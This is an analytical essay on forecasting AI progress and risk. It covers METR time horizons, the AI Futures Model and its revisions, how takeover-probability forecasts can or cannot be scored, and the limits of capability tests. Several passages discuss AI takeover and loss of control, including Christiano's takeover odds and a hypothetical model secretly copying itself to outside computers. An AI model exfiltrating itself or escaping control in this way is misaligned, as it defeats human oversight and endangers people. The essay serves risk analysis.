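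A rough calculation shows how so few tasks can produce such a wide interval. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth as long as its true 50% horizon, doubling the length of a task near the 50% horizon lowers the success rate by about 15 percentage points. With only ten tasks near that horizon, the standard error of the observed success rate is about 16 points, or roughly one doubling of the horizon. A 95% interval therefore extends about two doublings in each direction, which makes its upper end about 16 times its lower end, compared with 12 times for Opus 4.6.

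A 12-fold uncertainty in today's horizon equals 3.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the date is uncertain by more than a year, even if everyone agrees on the target. The trend is known more precisely than any single point on it because it is estimated from many models. But the newest models are the most informative about whether progress is speeding up, and METR's estimates for them are the least precise.

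METR has since raised the maximum task length it can measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. But timing people on tasks that last weeks or months is slow and expensive, so the further METR extends the scale, the more it has to estimate the human times that define it.

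The open-ended tasks also showed that models with long horizons can still do poorly at some kinds of work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement about work that no program can check. If automating AI research depends on that kind of judgement, extending a trend in checkable tasks may give a date that is too early.

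The horizon varies widely even among software tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's set. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's set. At the November doubling time, the horizon would take more than 15 months to grow by a factor of 20.

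Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger shortfall on real work. He infers models' METR horizons from their general benchmark scores, then compares them with OpenAI's and Google's own data for the same models on internal tasks. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference from Redwood Research's factor of two or three may be because Naam used inferred horizons instead of measured ones.

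If that ratio stayed at 33, AI's horizon on real work would double as fast as its horizon on METR's tasks, but would reach each length about 18 months later. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If this slower growth continues, the doubling time from METR's tasks is too short for real work, and each further doubling needed to reach the target adds to the error in the date.

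### The AI Futures Model

Before 2025, the best-known forecasts extrapolated trends in computing power rather than task length. In 2020 Cotra used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, and when someone could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her disputed assumptions held up, but that her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Her main error was to underestimate how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. She assumed efficiency gains of 30% a year, but the actual rate was about 200%. Over ten years, her rate compounds to a 14-fold gain and the actual rate to a 59,000-fold gain.

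The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, makes the progress of algorithms depend partly on AI itself. It tracks effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The user supplies projections of computing power and of the number of human researchers. From there the model works in a loop:

- As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The share follows an S-shaped curve.
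- Human and AI coders together produce the software for experiments. The experiments also need computing power, so extra coders bring diminishing returns.
- AI also improves at research judgement, which the AI Futures Project calls "research taste": choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. Better judgement gets more progress out of the same experiments.
- The research produces better algorithms, and these raise effective compute again.

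A simulated future reaches the Automated Coder milestone when AI can do all the coding, and the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone when its research judgement is also good enough. Each forecaster gives a range for every parameter. The model repeatedly draws values from those ranges, and the resulting spread of dates is its forecast.

The original version used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. A forecaster therefore had to choose a target horizon and a current doubling time, and decide whether each doubling would be easier or harder than the one before.

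The last of these choices can outweigh the others. Suppose that each doubling takes *r* times as long as the previous one. Then *n* doublings take

$$t = d\,\frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

The figures from November 2026 are a horizon of 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon reaches one working year in 20 months. With *r* = 0.9 it takes 16 months, and with *r* = 1.1 it takes 26. Reaching 125 years takes 45 months at a constant doubling time, 26 months with *r* = 0.9 and 84 months with *r* = 1.1. The choice of *r* therefore matters more when more doublings remain. The AI Futures Model applies this parameter to effective compute and not directly to calendar time, but the effect is similar.

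With *r* = 0.9, the infinitely many doublings take only 36 months in total, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. The AI Futures Project defends this feature, arguing that if AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some finite date. A physicist disagreed in a comment on the project's post. He estimated that a software engineer does about ten years of actual engineering in a career, so an AI with a reliable ten-year horizon would already be superhuman, and ordinary exponential growth would be enough to reach that horizon. Another reader replied that a mouse could not do some human tasks in any amount of time, and that people might likewise be unable to do some of a future AI's tasks.

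Kokotajlo accepted that constant exponential growth with a lower target was also a reasonable view. The two views are hard to separate using data, because an accelerating trend with a higher target can give the same date as a steady trend with a lower one, and a few years of noisy horizon measurements won't easily distinguish them.

### A smaller model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note that Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, reports that the parameter for whether doublings get easier or harder could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to pin that parameter down. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and he replaced it with a model that has eight and doesn't use time horizons at all. It consists of two equations:

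$$\frac{S'}{S} = \frac{C^{\zeta}}{S^{\beta}}\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{E}{CS}\right)^{v}}$$

*S* is the efficiency of AI software, and *S*′/*S* is its growth rate. *C* is computing power, and *L* is the number of human researchers. *f* is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do, and it follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Effective compute is *C* times *S*, and when it reaches *E*, AI can do half of these tasks. The exponent β measures how much harder the software becomes to improve as it gets better, and *v* measures how quickly gains in effective compute turn into automation.

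In Kwa's model, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI can do half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and when it can do 99%, each gets a hundred times as many. This does not make research a hundred times faster, because experiments still need computing power. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, the exponent on labour, α, is about 0.2, so a hundred times as much labour makes research about 2.5 times faster (100^0.2). In his simulations, growth in computing power contributes more to research output than growth in labour does.

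Kwa's median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032. Unlike the Automated Coder, this milestone covers research as well as coding. His model assumes that AI never takes over the last fraction of the work and that growth in the time horizon does not accelerate. He made both assumptions to be conservative. He also does not treat research judgement as a separate skill, so he offers the model as a forecast of when AI will automate AI research, not of how fast AI will improve afterwards.

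The date depends mostly on β and *v*. Under Kwa's range for *v*, effective compute has to grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold for AI to go from doing half the tasks to doing 73% of them. He assumes that software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, going from 50% to 73% takes seven to 20 months.

Kwa concludes that the main results of the AI Futures Model are fairly robust to simplification. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. His simplified model shows that early dates don't require 33 parameters or an accelerating time horizon. But it doesn't independently confirm the AI Futures Model's results, because he derived it from that model and took his parameter values from other timelines models and from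 asking around. He spent about 15 hours on it and could not usefully test it on past data, because AI had automated very little AI research before 2025.

### Nineteen months of revisions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its authors offered this as a plausible course of events, not as their median forecast. The AI Futures Project later explained that, when the scenario was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

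In December 2025, the new AI Futures Model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Much of this change came from a revised modelling assumption rather than news about AI. The AI Futures Project now expected AI to speed up research less in the period before coding was fully automated.

Two months later, the forecasters compared the scenario with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace on quantitative measures. At that rate, the scenario's year of rapid progress towards superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

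The medians for the Automated Coder then moved earlier twice:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, the AI Futures Project had new measurements from METR, including one for Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his target horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

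The simple formula shows roughly how much each change mattered. The longest 80% horizon that April was about an hour and a half, which is 12 doublings short of three working years. Those doublings take 66 months at the old pace and 48 at the new one. Lowering the target to one year removes another six months. Of the total reduction of 24 months, about three quarters comes from a faster measured trend and the rest from a change of opinion about what an Automated Coder requires. The full model, with its accelerating trend, moved Kokotajlo's median by only about 18 months.

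By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were dissatisfied with the time horizon. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they preferred, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies.

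The simplest version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the gain (uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

This method avoids relying on an uncertain target, but its starting point, the current uplift, is also uncertain. A study by METR had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic staff's answers averaged 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date in 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

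All three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's inputs, which the forecasters took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. This agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be, because one person chose the inputs for all three methods. The forecasters also acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Their uncertainty remained large, with Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder running from June 2027 to October 2070 and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030.

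In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The forecasters had also judged then that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace of *AI 2027*, but by the new measure events were five months ahead of it.

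The November forecast concerns the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo had given even odds in August that it would arrive before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it likely to arrive during 2027. They used several methods:

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
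| Extending the recent growth of AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point on a combined benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

To get the earliest date, the forecasters kept the August model and its parameter ranges but discarded every simulated future that did not match the new speed-up. This filtering is a sound way to update a model whose structure is right, but here it discards more than 96% of the runs, so the date depends on a small group with unusually fast progress. Lifland and colleagues also tried requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, and the date moved later because typical runs in that group had been accelerating even faster.

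### What the revisions show

Forecasters should change their dates when they get new evidence, so a moving median is not in itself a sign of failure. Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder moved by years, but those from December and April still fall inside the 80% intervals they gave in August.

The speed-up is harder to excuse. A result with a 4% chance can happen, but this forecast looked less than three months ahead, and the other two forecasters' settings had made the result even less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in August we had given a 10% chance that the model's structure was wrong in a way that made such a speed-up 30% likely rather than 4%. Seeing the speed-up would raise that 10% to about 45%. We then shouldn't put much trust in a date from the same model with a filter applied.

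However, the 1.7-fold figure is an inference and might be wrong. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed METR's findings at first but came to think that forecasters were updating too quickly. Anthropic may have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He also calculates that the trade-offs reported by OpenAI researchers imply that AI makes their work only about 1.3 times as fast. That speedup would accelerate overall progress by 10–12%, although he expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

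Tadepalli has a separate objection to the later part of the forecast. In the AI Futures Model, getting from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats top experts in every field mostly takes more AI research. Sceptics think it also takes data from other fields, which may be slow to collect. A speed-up inside an AI laboratory is weak evidence for either side.

Mowshowitz takes a position in between. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development. The gap between Tadepalli's 10–12% and the AI Futures Project's 70% is large, and Mowshowitz points out that even small differences in acceleration can move a date dramatically when growth is exponential.

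Lifland and colleagues accept that their model was wrong. They tried changing its parameters and structure to account for the surprise, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading explanations involves coding by AI that is close to the Automated Coder milestone but has not reached it. The December 2025 revision had moved dates later largely by assuming smaller speed-ups before coding was fully automated, but the forecasters now believe they are seeing a large speed-up before that point.

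Other errors in the model have made it forecast progress that is too fast. Until August 2026, it left out the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms. Adding that delay made very rapid progress in the final stages less likely. Lifland had also set his own forecasts later than his models' output to allow for unknown mistakes, because he thought models tend to leave out obstacles. He did so again in August, by less than before, but the next surprise pointed to an earlier date.

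The blogger titotal criticised the earlier *AI 2027* timelines model and advised readers to look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* replies that "the alternative to modeling is vibes", and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. November's events partly support both sides. The model's distribution was badly off after less than three months, but because the forecasters had published explicit probabilities, they could tell that the speed-up contradicted their model, and by how much.

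## Why can't a long-run risk forecast be checked for calibration?

A forecast of AI takeover has no early check like the one that exposed the errors in the AI Futures Project's August model. Until a takeover happens, almost any probability short of certainty is consistent with the evidence, and afterwards there may be nobody able to check the forecast.

### How to score a forecaster

To measure calibration, a scorekeeper groups resolved forecasts by stated probability and counts how often the events in each group happened. A common measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question it is

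$$(f - x)^2$$

where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event 90% scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of five events, and one of them happens. The four that don't happen score 0.04 each and the one that does scores 0.64, for an average of 0.16. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but didn't distinguish the event that happened from the others. Another forecaster, who gave 90% to the event that happened and 10% to each of the others, averages 0.01. Calibration alone takes little skill, since anyone who knows how often such events happen can achieve it by giving that frequency as every forecast.

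Five forecasts are also weak evidence of calibration. If twenty unrelated events each have a 10% chance of happening, there is a 12% chance that none of them will, so a forecaster who gave each one 10% and saw none happen could still be perfectly calibrated. Forecasts of an AI takeover can be checked against one event at most.

### Paul Christiano's two numbers

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave two forecasts of AI takeover. He heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

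In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano said that a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible, as quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person against the US military. A week later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he described the risk over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

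A constant hazard of 10% a year gives a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) over three years. For the three-year chance to reach 50% after a first year at 10%, the hazard has to average about 25% a year over the next two years. Taken at face value, the two forecasts imply that the danger is rising, as one would expect if AI capabilities grow faster than protection.

However, the numbers rest on different assumptions. The 10% allows for developers slowing down, while the coin flip assumes they go full speed ahead, which Christiano told Patel would make the risk "significantly more". If that means about 21% in the first year, a constant hazard gives 50% over three years, so the danger need not rise. He also said that much of the risk lies beyond the first year, which is consistent with a constant hazard, since 29 of the 50 percentage points would fall in the second and third years.

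Suppose November 2027 arrives without a takeover. Christiano gave that outcome a 90% chance, while a forecaster who put the risk at 1% would have given it 99%. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now give Christiano's a 48% chance of being right, down from 50%. If both annual risks stayed constant, it would take 32 years without a takeover for the combined ratio to fall below one in twenty.

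A takeover during the year would favour Christiano's number by ten to one. But people would no longer be in charge, and he thinks it reasonably likely that many of them would die. So the only usable evidence comes from safe years, and every safe year favours whoever gave the lowest risk. A ranking of forecasters by score would tend to keep the least worried at the top until a catastrophe happened.

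It may never be possible to score the coin-flip forecast, because it assumes that neither companies nor governments slow AI development. If either does, three years without a catastrophe would not be evidence against the forecast.

### Vague targets and slow feedback

News reports already differ about what Christiano predicted. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) makes the forecast conditional on AI labs failing to take proactive steps, which is a weaker condition than development at the greatest possible speed. A lab could take some precautions and hardly slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, keeps the condition about speed but omits the three-year limit from his opening summary. Anyone scoring the forecast in 2029 would have to decide which version to use.

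Making a question precise can change its subject, as it did with the panels' questions about AGI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) discusses a Metaculus question about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. The answer depended on how well AI did in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. More than 1,300 forecasters had put the chance at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, agreed with that figure but thought it meant little for policy.

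Sarma and colleagues describe a related difficulty in measuring progress toward general intelligence. AI abilities are uneven, so a system that outperforms people in 80% of fields may be very close to general intelligence or very far from it, depending on which fields remain. Forecasters who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about how much progress there has been.

Long waits also make it harder for forecasters to improve with practice. Someone who learns the outcome the next day can correct a bad habit within weeks. But by the time even a three-year forecast can be checked, the forecaster may have changed methods and the AI systems it covered may no longer be in use.

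### Does skill at short forecasts carry over?

Forecasters have track records on short-term questions, but none has one on AI takeover. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster can be well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores but badly calibrated on vague, distant questions. They also find no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh the views of AI researchers, who know the subject, against those of superforecasters, who know forecasting.

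Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill lasts for about a year. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites unpublished results from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which most questions ran for one to six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at picking the more likely outcome. Superforecasters did substantially better, and were about as accurate a year ahead as they were four months ahead. These data don't show how accurate they would be ten years ahead.

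According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one purpose of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was to look for a link between people's short-term accuracy and their long-term forecasts. Even a strong link would only show what good short-term forecasters tend to believe about extinction. Their accuracy on hydrogen prices and exam scores might have nothing to do with how they formed those beliefs.

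### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular pace. Chip makers came to plan around it, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that did not keep to that pace would fall behind. An early date for AGI could similarly bring AGI closer by attracting money and talent.

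A warning can help prevent the catastrophe it predicts. Christiano hopes that governments will slow AI development. If they do so because of warnings like his, and no takeover follows, the record will look the same as if the danger had never existed. To tell a successful warning from a false alarm, anyone scoring the forecast would need to know what would have happened without the warning.

### Decades-long forecasts in other fields

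Some 25-year forecasts can now be checked. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

The forecasters estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and excluded questions with obvious answers, such as whether Iceland would acquire nuclear weapons.

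On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the other forecasters. The specialists also beat a rule that gave every country the true average frequency, which nobody could have known in advance. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea in 2006.

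Specialists were no better than the other forecasters at predicting border changes (0.097 against 0.092). As forecasts looked further ahead, errors grew two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science needed to build a bomb is much better defined than the politics that changes borders.

The study is limited evidence that some people can forecast some things decades ahead. Only three countries changed their nuclear status, 65% of the answers were zero, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The nuclear specialists also had a list of candidates to rank and decades of experience of how states acquire nuclear weapons. Forecasters of AI takeover have neither, and the politics and incentives involved look more like those in the border questions than those in the nuclear ones.

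The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, which is a closer parallel. Proliferation specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse than the others if someone had. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody will ever know whether the true risk between 1997 and 2022 was 5% a year and the world was lucky, or whether the risk was a billion times smaller.

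Open Philanthropy searched for past exercises in technology forecasting that looked at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Some forecasts were precise enough to score, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. Others were too vague to score, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Most gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. There was usually no simple rule to compare them with either, which matters because a forecaster can get a high success rate by predicting only easy things.

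One of the better-known attempts to check long-range forecasts examined the 100 technology predictions in *The Year 2000*, a book by the futurologists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Richard Albright assembled eight experts from a range of scientific fields to judge the predictions (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The method was reasonable, but the study also has many of the limitations in Open Philanthropy's later review.

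*Futurism's Track Record* describes another reader's impression that futurists were much better at predicting what would become possible than when. It reports that they were often too optimistic about dates, while respectable opinion almost always underestimated what technology would eventually do. These impressions are informal, but they suggest that a forecaster can be reliable about whether a capability will arrive but not about the year.

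### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They say that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that no forecaster can supply one for these probabilities.

Most risk estimates come from counting similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class. A car insurer, for example, looks at past accidents among similar drivers. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these helps much in estimating how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Past harm from AI doesn't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that too few people have died from AI to establish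 a trend, and that any trend would describe current AI, not the future systems that people worry about.

A tested theory can sometimes replace a reference class. Scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer impacts become as their energy increases. Nobody has a comparable theory for estimating the risk of an AI takeover from today's AI failures.

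Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave close to zero.

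Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field. They argue that no track record could expose such a bias. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different questions, they would need on the order of a trillion questions before their Brier scores reliably showed who was better.

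Most of that trillion comes from letting the forecasters answer different questions, which makes luck a much larger factor in the comparison. If both answer the same questions, a similar calculation gives about 100,000 questions, of which only about 1,000 concern events with a chance below 1%. No individual will answer that many, but forecasting platforms together have resolved far more, so a habit of exaggerating small risks is detectable in principle. However, finding this habit on ordinary questions would not show whether forecasters also exaggerate the risk from AI.

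Defenders of the numbers reply that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost *L*. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, it is worth buying if the probability of the catastrophe, *p*, satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, very roughly a year of world output. The precaution is worth buying if *p*, the probability of the catastrophe, is above 0.1%. A government that declines to buy it is acting as though the probability were lower, even if it refuses to name a number.

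The example also shows that a wide range of estimates can still rule out some plans. Both medians from the tournament are above the 0.1% threshold, so both support the precaution. If the precaution cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 10%, and neither median would support it. At $50 billion, the threshold would be 0.5%, and the answer would depend on which median one accepts. The results also depend on the value of *L*. Some people treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss, so even a tiny probability justifies almost any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely his existence.

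People who refuse to give a number still make judgements about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development and say that restrictions are likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a judgement of probability about an event with no reference class. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied below their essay that policies should also do good if the risk is high. Their answer is that whoever wants to limit freedom has the burden of proof, but this principle has no bearing on how large the risk is. Others would put the burden on companies that expose the public to a danger, as drug regulators do.

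Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no published probability of AI catastrophe is backed by a track record, and that the available evidence can't settle whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the truth. A costly policy that depends on one of those numbers is therefore weakly supported. But they do not show that the risk is small, and their critics show that governments can't avoid weighing it when they make choices, though this doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate. The disagreement matters least for measures that are worth having across most of the range of estimates, and planners can look for more of these by planning without assuming a date for catastrophe.

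### Partial remedies

Without waiting for the outcome, anyone can test whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other, as with Christiano's 10% and 50%. A steady risk of 1% a year amounts to 63% over a century, but people often fail to add up risk over time. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their estimates too little for the longer periods. The nuclear specialists came closest to the correct arithmetic and were also the more accurate group, but consistent probabilities can still be badly wrong.

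Forecasts of nearer events can provide evidence sooner if the two sides disagree about them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who fear a takeover give a 60% chance that a company will catch a model secretly copying itself to outside computers by the end of 2027, and sceptics give 5%. If this happens, the result favours the worried side by 12 to 1. If it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, which favours the sceptics much more strongly than the 0.91 from a year without a takeover.

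Short-run questions that would separate forecasters are hard to find because they may agree about the early steps and disagree only about a later one. Two forecasters might both give a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. If one thinks it would lead to a takeover 60% of the time and the other thinks 3%, they put the overall risk at 20% and 1%, but they would get identical scores on the question about superintelligence. Few people changed their minds during the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that opposing sides should design their tests together and state in advance how far each possible result would change their minds.

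Conditional forecasts can show where people disagree. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both gave North Korea an 18% chance of having nuclear weapons by 2007. One thought the regime had a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it did. The other thought it had a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it did. Despite giving the same overall forecast, they disagreed almost completely about what to watch for and what to do.

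Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for a more practical reason, which is that officials can learn little from a 20% chance of an event about whether their own actions would change it. They want forecasters to estimate how AI progress would differ under different investments or diplomatic strategies. But only one of those policies will be tried, so most of the forecasts will never resolve. A careless reader can also mistake these forecasts for estimates of a policy's effects. Suppose governments pause AI only when they see alarming evidence, and the pause then cuts the risk from 40% to 20%. Without such evidence they don't pause, and the risk is 5%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster will give a higher risk with a pause (20%) than without one (5%), even though the pause halves the risk when it is used.

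Organisers can also reward people for predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. It produces a score immediately, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it for distant questions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. It assumes that people who study a question harder will move towards the truth and expect others to do the same. Where there is little evidence to study, the safest way to predict the group's answer is to stay close to the last published median. If everyone expects the group to say 3%, a forecast of 3% will score best whether the true risk is 0.01% or 30%. Over repeated tournaments, forecasters could come to agree more closely without learning anything new about the danger.

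## Why doesn't testing show how close the danger is?

If a test could measure the danger directly, nobody would need to trust a forecaster's judgement. An engineer can estimate when a bridge will become unsafe from three numbers: the load that would break it, the heaviest load it carries now, and how fast that load is growing. With the same kinds of numbers for an AI hazard, we could estimate when it will arise.

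AI tests are most useful for measuring the growth rate, because developers can run the same test on successive models. For loss of control, the tests don't show where the threshold lies, and they give only a rough idea of how close current systems are to it.

### The threshold and the distance to it

Even a perfect measurement of an AI model's abilities would not show how close it is to escaping human control for good, because nobody knows how much ability that takes. Engineers can calculate a bridge's breaking load because people have loaded samples of the same materials and parts until they broke. No AI system has escaped human control for good, so nobody has observed how capable a system must be to do it. The ability required also falls when a company gives its models wider permissions and rises when defenders fix weaknesses in their software.

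The same problem affects tests for misuse. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which expert teams worked on biology projects with help from Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

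Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's next threshold for biological risk, but wanted to know what score would have crossed it. How soon a model will cross the threshold depends on that score. If each new model multiplied the time saved by 1.8, as this one did, a threshold of 30 days saved would be little more than one model away, and a threshold of 120 days would be between three and four models away. He also doubts that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

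Even when a threshold is set in advance, people may not be able to tell when a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

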